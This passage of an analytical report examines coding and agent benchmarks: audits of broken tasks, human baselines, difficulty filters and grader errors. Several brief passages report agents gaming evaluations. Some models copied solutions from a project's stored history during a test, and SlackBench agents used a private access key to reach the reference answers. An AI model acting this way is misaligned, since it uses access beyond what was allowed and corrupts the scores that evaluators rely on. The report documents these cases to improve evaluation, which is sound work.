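
Removing the flagged tasks raises scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the best submission's score rises from 79.2% to 84.1% without the tasks that have major issues, and to 90.8% without those that have any issue. The auditor was given recorded attempts, so it may have been more likely to flag tasks that agents had failed, although Wang and colleagues found that it also flagged a fair number that agents had passed.

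### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The new benchmark also takes its tasks from the history of software projects, and 731 of them are public. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 but later withdrew the recommendation after its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The audit is especially informative because people and agents judged the same tasks.

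An automatic filter first analyzed each task's instruction and tests, along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of these 286 then ran in parallel. In one, agents built on OpenAI's Codex inspected the code, ran tests and studied how attempts had failed. The agents made several independent passes, and then a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and judged it from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis.

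The agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's published estimate is about 30%. The engineers more often found several faults in one task. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

OpenAI concludes that the agents' review was conservative, but the engineers may have been too strict. If they knew that the filter had flagged every task they saw, they had a reason to expect faults. OpenAI does not mention mixing in unflagged tasks for comparison.

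The kinds of fault the engineers identified overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks that both reviews called broken, but the totals limit it to between 163 and 200. This means the two reviews agreed on whether a task was broken for between 57% and 83% of the 286 tasks. Even at 83%, Cohen's kappa would be only 0.51, because both reviews called most tasks broken and so would often agree by chance.

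Neither review covered the other 445 tasks. If 5% of those are broken, the broken share of the benchmark rises from the engineers' 34% to 37%, and if 20% are broken, it rises to 46%. The filter was probably more likely to miss some kinds of fault, such as tests that accept incomplete work, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts and those tests produce few failures.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post published the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, suggests that such tasks are common. Its author independently audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help. The most common faults were tests that barely check the requested behavior and instructions with detailed requirements that no test covers. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests still provide an email address. Another task has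 a test that passes only if the program gives a wrong answer, returning false for the true statement that 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4.

A commenter on the post had audited the full benchmark and considered 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's reviews found similar shares, with agents flagging 23% and engineers 25%, not counting tasks whose main fault is that the tests check too little. Auto Benchmark Audit, which worked without recorded attempts, reported major issues in only 12% of the tasks but some kind of issue in 31%.

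### How agents pass broken tasks

The best model passed 587 of the 731 tasks (80.3%). If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If 200 are broken, as the agents counted, it passed at least 56 of them.

Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests check too little. This was the problem the engineers named most often for about 69 tasks, and the agents for about 30. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 36 other broken tasks by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents'.

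The model may also have remembered solutions from its training, as GPT-5.2 apparently did on SWE-bench Verified. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, sees the same weakness in SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from a project's stored history during the test.

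An agent can also pass an unfair test without cheating. If the test requires a function to have a particular name, an agent that follows the project's naming habits may happen to choose it. The reviewers may also have been wrong about some tasks, and when an agent passes without having seen the solution, that is some evidence that the instruction was clearer than they thought.

OpenAI's totals don't show how much each explanation contributes, but individual tasks can provide some evidence. In one task from the OpenLibrary project, the instruction calls for a single space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instruction will fail. If agents regularly pass a task like this, they have probably seen the solution.

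### Do models share blind spots?

If models write the tasks, attempt them and audit them, a mistaken assumption that most models share could go unnoticed at every stage. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen when a model checks its own work. They had 19 models write graders for 222 agent tasks, then ran the graders on 4,993 hidden test cases. Depending on the model, the graders rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones.

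In one of these tasks, an agent deals with a customer's credit card and is allowed to look up the customer's past disputes. GPT-6 Astra wrote a grader that forbids this lookup, so the grader failed all nine valid solutions. The model had tested the grader on its own solution, which didn't include the lookup. The pylint developers made a similar mistake when they wrote tests that only their own fix could pass. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88–96% of wrong rejections came from graders that rejected every solution, valid or not. Running those graders on one known correct solution would have exposed the problem.

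An auditor has an easier job, since it can read a reference solution that someone else wrote. BenchGuard's results on BIXBench suggest that the faults different models miss partly overlap. Four of the 24 faults were missed by all five models. That is more than the one or so expected if the models had missed faults independently, each at its own rate, but fewer than the 11 that the best single model missed.

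Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared models with people more directly in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They took 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and asked whether the agent had really failed. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model judged all 150, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including every run on which the models had disagreed. On those 104 runs, the two models agreed with each other more often (89%) than with either human group (76–82%). The two human groups agreed with each other 86% of the time.

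The combined verdict was that 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%) were scored wrongly. In 16 of them the agent had completed the task, and in seven the task was broken. People flagged at least as many of these errors as the models did. Among the 104 runs, the human groups judged 20.2% and 13.5% of the failures to be wrongly scored, compared with 13.5% for GPT-5.5 and 7.7% for Claude. The models depended heavily on screenshots. Without them, GPT-5.5 recognized eight completed tasks instead of 14, and Claude recognized six instead of 10.

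Supporters of model audits point out that people make the final decision, which works well against false alarms but doesn't help with faults that no model flags, because nobody looks at those tasks. People may also be too easily persuaded by a model's explanation, much as reviewers who see the reference answer tend to find the question clear. OpenAI's researcher, who worked from the agents' summaries, called fewer tasks broken than the engineers, who first judged the tasks themselves. This fits the concern, though five engineers and one researcher could differ for many other reasons.

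Human verdicts are not a perfect standard either. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five professional annotators label each of 1,500 items in seven datasets, using detailed guidelines revised after a trial round. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, still ranged from 0.39 on a medical privacy task to 0.84 on sorting bills into categories. A group of model annotators, tuned on 200 labelled examples per dataset, came within about 0.02 of the human kappa on average. Whether an instruction leaves out too much is also a matter of judgment. If people agree on it only as well as they did on medical privacy, a model that disagrees with one reviewer is not necessarily wrong.

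### Dividing the work between people and models

Some faults take no judgment to find, so ordinary programs can check for them first. Yin and colleagues ran each benchmark's own grader on prepared solutions, both right and wrong. They repeated the runs to see whether the verdicts changed, and altered the grader's checks one at a time to see which ones affected a verdict. They excluded 45 of their 267 original tasks because of faults in the source benchmarks. The 45 included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of which were excluded because the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

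Models can then read every task. BenchGuard's five models together cost about 29 cents per task, while paying a person $15 an hour to answer one of GAIA's easiest questions blind costs about $1.70. Models from several companies will find more problems than a single model will, and giving them recorded attempts at the tasks usually helps if the recordings are detailed enough.

People should examine the flagged tasks, preferably before reading the model's argument, as OpenAI's engineers did. They should also examine a random sample of the unflagged tasks. If the engineers had reviewed 60 randomly chosen tasks from the 445 unflagged ones in SWE-Bench Pro and found none broken, OpenAI could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the 445 were broken. Blind re-answering is still useful for ambiguous questions, because a model that interprets a question only one way may fail to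 flag the ambiguity.

People also need to approve the repairs. BenchGuard suggests one for each fault, but a repair can change what a task measures. For example, one could repair the BIXBench task with the two missing samples by telling agents to leave them out or by putting them back into the reference solution. Either repair would make the task consistent, but the correct answer might differ between them, so a biologist should decide which analysis makes sense.

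## How is the human score measured?

People answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly but solved 29% of BrowseComp's. BrowseComp's questions are harder, but the conditions also differed. A human score depends on who answers the questions, how much time they have, which tools they may use, how much they are paid and what counts as a success. Changing one of these can move the score on the same questions by tens of percentage points.

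### Whose score is it?

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI. This makes sense for abilities that most adults have, but nearly everyone in the sample would score zero on research mathematics, so benchmark makers usually recruit experts for specialist tasks.

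A team can summarize the results of the people it tests in several ways. Suppose three members of the public and three lawyers answer the same ten questions about law.

| Person | Questions answered correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public A | 1, 2 | 20% |
| Member of the public B | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| Member of the public C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| Lawyer D | 1, 2, 3, 7, 9 | 50% |
| Lawyer E | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
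| Lawyer F | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 70% |

The average member of the public scores 30%, the average lawyer 60% and the best individual 70%. For each of questions 1 to 9, at least one person answers correctly, so the pooled score is 90%. An agent that scores 65% beats the average lawyer but not the best individual.

The best individual's score partly reflects luck. If all three lawyers had the same 60% chance on every question, the highest of their three scores would still average about 73%. The pooled score is hard for a real group to reach, because the group would have to recognize which member was right on each question. If the three lawyers decided by majority vote, they would get only the first six questions right.

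*H-ARC* (2024) found a large difference between people's average score and their pooled score, which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one person solved it. It tested 1,729 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, on ARC, a set of grid puzzles that test abstract reasoning. Each worker got five puzzles. On the harder of two sets, people solved 64.2% of the puzzles on average, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. The pooled score depends heavily on how many people try each puzzle, which was about ten here. Even if only a third of people can solve a puzzle, there is a 98% chance that at least one person in a group of ten will.

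Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which about forty strong students and experts, in eight teams, attempted 23 very hard mathematics problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, the best team solved 26%, and at least one team solved 35%. No team had an expert in each of the four advanced fields, so a well-chosen team would probably score above 19%. The 35% is too high as a human score because it combines eight attempts at each problem.

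The choice of problems mattered even more. On the eight problems that required only an undergraduate background, the average team scored around 50%. When Epoch AI adjusted the results to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty, the average team's score rose to 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same adjustment would give OpenAI's o4-mini 37%, though it scored only 19% on the full benchmark, so the adjusted human scores are probably too high as well.

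### Time, tools and pay

*VeriWeb* (2025) is a benchmark of long web searches for which people wrote the reference answers, usually in sessions of one to two hours. It predicts that people would score very close to 100% without a time limit. With only 12 minutes per task, roughly as long as agents take, it reports human scores ranging from 1% to 47%. The figure near 100% mostly reflects that people wrote the reference answers. Someone new to the questions would probably do worse, as GAIA's second annotators did.

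For *K-BrowseComp*, four native Korean speakers tried 60 questions, with one person per question. They had 30 minutes for each and could use search engines but no AI assistants. They answered 9 correctly (15%) and 7 incorrectly, and ran out of time on the other 44 without giving an answer. GPT-5.5 had answered 26 of the same 60 correctly, with a limit of ten searches per question. More time would probably have raised the human score, and more searches might have raised the agent's, but there is no obvious way to equate the two limits.

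Pay can affect how hard people try and which questions they try. Epoch AI offered prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 to the top three teams, and $150 to other participants. Teams got two points for an advanced problem, one for an easier problem, and an extra point for each field in which they solved something. A team that wanted to win therefore had a reason to try advanced problems in several fields, even if it solved fewer problems overall, but the reported 19% counts every problem equally. Epoch AI did not compare different prizes, so its results can't show how much the money changed the score.

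### What counts as a success?

In SWE-bench, the developers' own fix passes the tests by design, so one could say that people score 100%. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) instead looks at whether maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, would accept the change. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes, along with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes.

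METR therefore reports agents' results as a share of that 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's changes, the agent would score 50%. This is fairer than measuring agents against a 100% acceptance rate, since maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that had already been accepted once. But the 68% is based on only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%, so the same agent's score could be anywhere from 43% to 63%.

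### Three human trials

The trials for BrowseComp, SlackBench and HUME differ in nearly every one of these choices.

| Trial | People | Conditions | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Experienced human trainers | Could give up after two hours | 29.2% solved, 25% matched the reference |
| SlackBench | Three outside researchers | AI tools allowed | 84.5% |
| HUME | Three annotators with experience in language processing | No access to reference answers or models' predictions | 77.6 on a mix of measures |

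Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, reports the human results for BrowseComp in *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*. The trainers tried 1,255 questions and thought they had solved 29.2% of them. Of those answers, 86.4% matched the reference answer, which is about 25% of all the questions. Weights & Biases takes this as confirmation that the questions are tough but fair.

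That is a fair conclusion for the questions people solved. In the other 50 or so cases where someone gave an answer, the person or the reference may have been wrong, or the question may have had two valid answers. The trainers gave up on the remaining 71%, so those questions never passed a blind check. This is a general weakness of blind re-answering, since the harder a question is, the less likely anyone is to notice a wrong reference answer.

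*SlackBench* (Li, Mao et al., 2026) tests agents on 140 tasks in a simulated research workplace with about 3,000 chat messages, as well as code and documents. In some tasks, the agent must find a fact or write a summary. In others, it must point out a false premise or identify which team member has been avoiding work. Three researchers who had not helped build the benchmark did the tasks with AI tools such as Claude Code. They scored 91% on searching, 90% on recognizing unanswerable questions, 82% on summaries and 75% on judging people's behaviour.

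The overall human score of 84.5% is a plain average of the four category scores, although the categories contain between 14 and 58 tasks. If every task counted equally, the human score would be 87.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the 84.5% is 77% to 92%, which includes the best agent's score of 80.25%. Three participants are also too few to estimate well how much other researchers' scores would vary.

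*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 13 embedding models on the same items, drawn from 16 datasets in several languages. Embedding models are not agents. They turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, which is useful for searching and sorting. People averaged 77.6 and the best model 80.1. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, all men aged 20 to 35, and each dataset contributed only 20 to 50 items. Two people labelled the English items, but only one labelled the items in each other language. The human score of 95% for judging sentiment in Arabic comes from one man labelling fewer than 50 texts.

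*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines, which are studies that measure how people do on tests meant for AI models. The review used a checklist covering how researchers design, carry out and report baselines. Wei and colleagues concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Claims that a model is "superhuman" often rest on such baselines.

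*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, but its questions about human baselines would suit any benchmark. Under this standard, a report should describe the people, explain how the researchers recruited them and elicited their performance, give statistics on that performance, and explain how their test differed from the AI's. SlackBench does fairly well by this standard. It reports how many people took part, that they were independent of the project, what tools they had, and a confidence interval. But its agents had 20 minutes per question, and there is no time limit in the description of the human trial.

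### Hard task or bad question?

A low human score can mean that a task is hard or that nobody could give the expected answer except by luck. HUME probably includes some tasks of the second kind. One dataset requires a single emotion for each message, including "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous." People chose the expected emotion only 45.8% of the time and agreed little with each other (kappa 0.39). In another task, people grouped scientific papers by subject, and their groupings agreed no better than chance. This is understandable, since a paper on learning from video and sound could go under vision, audio or machine learning.

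On the scientific papers, people scored 49.2 and the best model scored 84.6. El Assadi and colleagues suspect that models do well on such datasets by reproducing the habits of their labellers. This is plausible for emotion labels, but the papers' labels come from the categories of the arXiv research archive, and a model could be better than people at predicting those. The annotators made up their own groups, so their low score doesn't show that they misunderstood the papers.

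El Assadi and colleagues recommend repairing or removing datasets with a kappa below 0.4, or with a correlation below 0.6 between annotators' ratings or rankings. That rule would be too strict for difficult search questions. If two people each have an independent 30% chance of finding an answer, both will find it only 9% of the time. Otherwise they will rarely agree, because there are many possible wrong answers, so low agreement is normal even for a sound question.

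Showing people the reference answer and its evidence after they attempt a question helps distinguish hard questions from bad ones. People should accept the answer if the question is merely hard, but if it is bad, they may be able to defend another answer or show that the evidence doesn't support the reference answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, used both kinds of test on synthesized questions about recent events. Six people each tried 100 questions, with a web browser, no AI assistant and two hours per question. They solved 22% and gave up on the rest. Other evaluators saw the evidence behind 400 questions and checked that the evidence was correct, that the question was unambiguous and consistent with the evidence, and that the answer followed. Of these questions, 87.8% passed all three checks. Even if people failed every faulty question, faults would explain only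 about 12 of the 78 percentage points they missed. Difficulty probably explains most of the rest, although evaluators who see the evidence can miss ambiguity in a question.

If several people independently give the same answer and it differs from the reference, the reference may be wrong or the question may have two answers. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check with models before the human trial. They had six models try each question three times and dropped any question for which more than 80% of the 18 attempts gave the same wrong answer. In K-BrowseComp's trial, the seven wrong answers would be the natural place to look for faulty questions or reference answers, because the 44 blanks mostly show that people ran out of time.

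One success can also be good evidence that a question is sound. If one expert solves an open-ended problem without having seen the answer, the problem is almost certainly solvable, even if a hundred others fail.

### When tasks are too hard for unaided people

Many benchmark makers have relied on unaided people to prove that a task is possible. But in the EvoBrowseComp trial, people gave up on about 468 of 600 attempts after two hours each. Those attempts add up to about 936 hours, which would cost about $14,000 at $15 an hour. If a task takes a skilled person a month, few teams can afford to pay one person to finish it as a check, let alone several people to get an average.

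One proposal is to give people the best available AI models and accept their success as proof that the task is possible, however much of the work the AI did. Someone has to check how each success came about, because a person could pass an impossible task without noticing that the AI had copied the answer. During the development of SlackBench, some agents used a private access key to open the online repository that held the reference answers. If people fail even with AI, the task may still be possible for a better model.

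A known solution can also prove that a task is possible, as the developers' fix does in SWE-bench. But it proves only that someone with the developers' knowledge could pass, as the pylint task with its unstated function name showed. A solution from a person who worked from the agent's instructions, with or without AI, is better evidence because that person started with the same information as the agent. If a human baseline isn't feasible, McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to explain why and provide another comparison.

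The score of people with AI tools is not a human score in the usual sense. It measures what people can do with a particular model, so it will tend to rise as models improve, even if the people stay the same. A useful measure of what the combination adds is

$$\text{gain}=T-\max(H,A),$$

where $T$ is the score of people and AI together, $H$ the score of people alone and $A$ the score of the AI alone. If people score 50%, the AI 70% and the two together 80%, the gain is 10 points. If the two together score only 65%, the AI does better by itself.

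Li and colleagues did not test people without AI, so their results can't show the full gain. Their three researchers scored about four points more than the best agent and about 11 more than the best agent that ran on Claude Code. But on the 20 questions about people's behaviour, the best agent scored 83% and the researchers scored 75%. Although that difference is fewer than two questions, it suggests that someone with an AI assistant doesn't always do better than a strong AI alone.

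### Evaluating people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that evaluation should focus mainly on how well people and AI perform together. They think benchmarks guide what developers build. In their view, comparing AI alone with people alone encourages developers to replace workers and gives them little reason to build systems that ask clarifying questions, admit uncertainty or help people learn. They cite research in which a more accurate AI made the combined performance worse because people found it harder to predict.

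Kulveit and colleagues would measure the quality and speed of the joint work, how smoothly the person and the AI work together, and the effects on the person, such as how much they learn and whether they know when to trust the AI. Because human participants are expensive, they propose three levels of testing. Developers would test every model alone, use simulated people to try out ways of working together, and bring in real participants mainly when a system is close to release. People's results also vary, so researchers could have the same people work under different conditions. Kulveit and colleagues admit that simulated people probably show too little fatigue, emotion and bias, and would use simulations only for early screening.

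Kulveit and colleagues make a reasonable claim that different benchmarks would lead to better outcomes for workers, but they support it mainly with economic theory. The evidence they cite on how well people and AI work together is mixed. In one study of how people appraise medical and scientific evidence, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. In another, adding an AI teammate often reduced communication, coordination and trust.

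They want to keep tests of AI working alone, and they accept that self-driving cars need them. Agents that will work without supervision need them too, because a joint score for a person and an agent can hide the agent's mistakes. A joint score of 95% could come from an agent that is right 95% of the time, or from one that is right 60% of the time and works with a person who corrects most of its errors.

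## How does the selection of questions shape the gap?

Even a well-run human trial measures people only on the questions a benchmark's makers kept. Two common ways of choosing questions widen the gap between people and agents before anyone tests a new agent. Keeping the questions on which people agree raises the human score, and keeping the questions that a model fails lowers that model's score.

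### Keeping the questions on which people agree

Mialon and colleagues calculated GAIA's human score of 92% using only new annotators' answers to valid draft questions. A draft could be valid only if at least one of its two new annotators gave the same answer as the writer, so drafts where neither did could not lower the score. Under this rule, the score can't fall below 50%, however badly people do.

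The annotators matched the writer 92% of the time on the valid drafts, but only about 68.5% of the time over all 623 drafts. The second rate is calculated from the GAIA paper's breakdown of the checks, in which both annotators matched the writer on 55% of the drafts, one did on 27%, and neither did on 18%. It is consistent with the rate on the valid drafts, which were 68% of the total and so contribute 63 percentage points (0.68 × 0.92). On each of the other drafts, at most one of the two annotators can have matched the writer, which adds between 0 and 16 points, so the overall rate must lie between 63% and 79%.

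There is good reason not to use 68.5% as the human score, since it would count the question writers' mistakes against the people who exposed them. An ambiguous question has no right answer, so a person who picks a different reading from the writer's hasn't failed, and neither has a person who contradicts a wrong reference answer. Agents didn't have to answer the discarded drafts either. If GPT-4 with plugins, which scored 15% on the published questions, had also got 15% of the valid drafts right and none of the others, it would have scored about 10% over all drafts, and the gap would have been 58 points instead of 77. Most of that difference probably comes from drafts that nobody could fairly answer, so it does little to discredit the 77-point gap.

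A smaller problem remains, which is that the same answers decided both which questions were valid and how well people did on them. If both annotators happen to get a sound question wrong, it can look just like a broken one. Suppose each person has an independent chance $p$ of answering any sound question correctly, and the team keeps a question only if at least one of two people gets it right. The human score on the kept questions is then

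$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^2}=\frac{1}{2-p}.$$

GAIA's human score of 92% corresponds to a true rate of about 91%, so the rule barely affected it. But if people's true rate were 30%, roughly their rate on BrowseComp, the same rule would produce a human score of 59%. The rule can therefore make human scores badly misleading on questions that people find hard.

Having new people answer the finished set avoids this and would also cover questions the team repaired after the first check. GAIA seems to have about 40 repaired questions that agents have to answer but that don't count towards the human score.

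### Keeping the questions that models fail

A difficulty filter keeps only the questions that a reference model fails. Questions that every model answers correctly don't help to compare models, and the filter also removes many questions that a model can answer from memory. Huang and colleagues filtered ORION's questions this way, which helps explain why the three search systems they then tested all scored under 30%.

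But models also fail broken questions, and the filter can't distinguish those from hard ones. Suppose a program writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are broken, and the reference model solves 60% of the 900 sound ones. The filter removes the 540 drafts that the model solves and leaves 360 sound ones and all 100 broken ones, so the broken share rises from 10% to 22%. Annotators then check the remaining 460 drafts and catch 80% of the broken ones, which leaves 20 broken questions among 380, or about 5%. Without the filter, the same check would have left 20 among 920, or about 2%.

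The table below adds scores to this example. No person or model passes a broken question. People solve 90% of the sound questions at every stage. An outside model, which took no part in the filtering, matches the reference model by solving 60% of the sound drafts, including a third of those that the reference model failed.

| Stage | Questions | Broken | People | Outside model | Reference model |
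|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts | 1,000 | 10% | 81% | 54% | 54% |
| After the difficulty filter | 460 | 22% | 70% | 26% | 0% |
| After the human check | 380 | 5% | 85% | 32% | 0% |

The gap between people and the outside model doubles from 27 points to 54, although neither has become better or worse. The human check removes most of the broken questions, which widens the gap further because people's scores rise more than the model's.

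This example assumes that people do as well on the questions the reference model gets wrong as on the others. If those questions are harder for people too, the human score falls and the gap widens less. On GAIA, people's scores fell only slightly with difficulty, from 94% at the easiest level to 87% at the hardest, while GPT-4 with plugins fell from 30% to 0%. A benchmark of only the easiest questions would have shown a gap of 64 points, and one of only the hardest would have shown a gap of 87.

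A better reference model raises the share of broken questions further, because it leaves fewer sound ones. If it solved 95% of the sound drafts, only 45 would remain alongside the 100 broken ones, and 31% of the questions left after the human check would be broken. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found a similar concentration of faults among the tasks that o3 did not solve consistently.

The filter also changes which kinds of fault remain. A task with a lenient grader is easy to pass, so the filter tends to remove it, while a task with an overly strict grader tends to stay. The remaining faults will mostly lower agents' scores.

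### Why the reference model loses most

The reference model scores 0% in the table because its score comes from the same answers that were used to select the questions. If it were run on those questions again, it would probably pass a few that it had failed by chance. It would still tend to do worse than an equally good outside model, because the filter kept questions that expose the reference model's particular weaknesses, such as facts it never learned or a kind of table it misreads, and the outside model's weaknesses are somewhat different.

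Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this with 18 language models, all small by today's standards. They used four existing question sets, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two about common sense. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the questions, then removed the questions the classifiers usually got right. They then gave the remaining questions to all 18 models.

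When the strongest model filtered the questions, scores on one of the sets fell from mostly 80–90% to 45% at best, where guessing would give about 33%. The ranking of the models also depended on which model did the filtering. Almost every model ranked several places lower on questions filtered with its own representations, and none ranked higher.

For the two question sets about sentences, Phang and colleagues also had labels from five people per question. The stronger the filtering model, the less these people agreed about the questions that remained. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether those questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, but filtering that concentrates bad questions would lower agreement in this way.

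They suggest that filtering with several different models might spread the penalty more fairly, but they don't expect it to reduce the share of questions on which people disagree. They also advise against using the filtering model to measure the filtered set's difficulty. Their experiments involved short questions and no tools, so the size of the effect may differ for agents. But a model should still be penalized whenever a benchmark's makers select questions by its failures. If they filter with one company's model and it scores below a competitor's, the result doesn't show that the competitor's model is better.

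### The ceiling set by broken questions

An agent's score on a set with some broken questions is

$$S=(1-b)\,a+b\,g,$$

where $b$ is the broken share, $a$ is the agent's success rate on sound questions, and $g$ is the share of broken questions that it passes anyway. If $g$ is zero, even a perfect agent scores only $1-b$. In the example above, the ceiling is 78% after the difficulty filter and 95% after the human check.

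When $g$ is zero, broken questions lower the agent's score by $a \times b$, so better agents lose more points. If 5% of the questions are broken, an agent that solves 15% of the sound ones loses less than one point, while an agent that solves 95% loses almost five. Broken questions therefore can't explain GAIA's gap in 2023. Even if a fifth of the published questions had been broken, GPT-4 with plugins would have solved only about 19% of the sound ones (15 ÷ 0.8).

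Broken questions matter much more once agents are about as good as people. Suppose people and an agent each solve 92% of sound questions. If the benchmark's makers measure people only on valid questions, as GAIA's did, and 5% of the agent's questions are broken, people score 92% and the agent scores 87%, a gap that comes entirely from the broken questions.

The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 affected good and bad agents differently, as this formula predicts, because an agent that rarely solves hard tasks gains little when a hard task becomes solvable. *Benchmarks as Software* compares 19 agents before and after the repair of 28 tasks, 19 of which were hard. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, rose three places and scored more than seven points higher on the repaired version than the overall trend predicted. The two weakest agents, which had both scored below 40%, did slightly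 worse after the repairs.

Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. In these five, the share of attempts that passed rose from 15% or less to over 50%, mainly because the old graders had rejected valid solutions. Some agents' scores moved by as much as 12 points, but the ranking stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.96). Wang and colleagues found changes of a similar size when they removed flawed tasks instead of repairing them. Average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

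### ELT-Bench before and after correction

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how correction changes a score. ELT-Bench has 100 tasks in which an agent collects data from several sources, loads it into a warehouse (a large database for analysis), and turns it into 203 specified tables. A table passes only if every column matches the reference.

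In the original results, agents appeared almost unable to complete the last step. SWE-Agent, a program that lets a language model work on software, got 1% of the tables right with Claude Sonnet 3.5. Zanoli and colleagues reran it with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it got 46 of the 203 tables right (22.7%). They then investigated 81 tasks in which the agent's tables had failed.

These tables contained 660 columns that didn't match the reference. For each one, Claude Opus 4.5 looked for a database query that would reproduce the reference values, and a data engineer reviewed its report. They attributed 442 mismatches to the agent and 218 (33%) to the benchmark:

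- In 156 columns, the grader rejected an answer that was equivalent to the reference. One column asks for the growth rate of each country's gross national product. The agent gave 0.0441 for Aruba, while the reference had the same figure as a percentage, 4.41.
- In 32 columns, the description was ambiguous. For example, one asks how many football matches each team won in "the 2010 season", although a season runs over two calendar years.
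- In 30 columns, no reasonable reading of the task led to the reference values. One column is supposed to mark posts by a website's "most influential user". The reference marks posts by two users with a reputation score of exactly 995, even though others have scores above 87,000.

Zanoli and colleagues corrected the grader and removed the 30 columns with unreliable reference values. They tested each change separately and then both together.

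| Version of the benchmark | Tables that SWE-Agent got right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 22.7% |
| Without the 30 unreliable columns | 50 | 24.6% |
| With the corrected grader | 61 | 30.0% |
| With both changes | 66 | 32.5% |

The original benchmark had rejected 20 of the 66 tables that passed after correction, or 30%. A second agent, built differently but running on the same model, went from 41 passing tables to 66, so the original had rejected 38% of its good tables. If the benchmark's faults were equally common among the tables these agents couldn't build, a perfect agent that formatted its answers the same way would have scored about 62–70% on the original. The highest possible score depends partly on the agent, because a grader that requires percentages fails only the agents that write decimals.

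When whole tables are graded, one unreliable column can spoil the grade for the entire table. Only 1.2% of columns had unreliable reference values, but an average table has about 12 columns. If the bad columns were scattered at random, they would spoil about one table in seven.

The correction is well supported where it changed a verdict. Three engineers, without knowing either grader's verdict, compared the agent's output with the reference in 20 columns that only the corrected grader accepted. They judged all 20 equivalent. Removing the 30 columns also seems justified, because engineers who wrote their own queries for them agreed with each other only 58% of the time on average. Like GAIA's selection, this removes questions on which people disagree.

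It is less clear that 32.5% is the right score. Zanoli and colleagues kept the 32 ambiguous columns because they think agents should be able to handle unclear instructions. That would make sense if an agent could ask what "the 2010 season" means, or if the grader accepted either reading, but here the agent has to guess which reading the grader accepts. The engineers also examined 15 columns that both graders had rejected and judged at least seven equivalent to the reference (the paper's figures for this sample are inconsistent). This suggests the corrected grader is still too strict.

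Zanoli and colleagues audited only failures, so they could not find wrong tables that the grader had accepted, and their corrections could only raise the score. Most of the gap to a perfect score remains after the corrections. Two thirds of the tables still fail, and the agent was responsible for two thirds of the mismatched columns.

### Errors that narrow the gap

A lenient grader adds most to the score of whoever fails most often. If it passes a tenth of all failed attempts, people who really complete 92% of the tasks score 92.8%, while an agent that completes 50% scores 55%. The gap shrinks from 42 points to about 38. If a person checks the human answers properly and only the agent's answers go through the lenient grader, the gap shrinks to 37 points.

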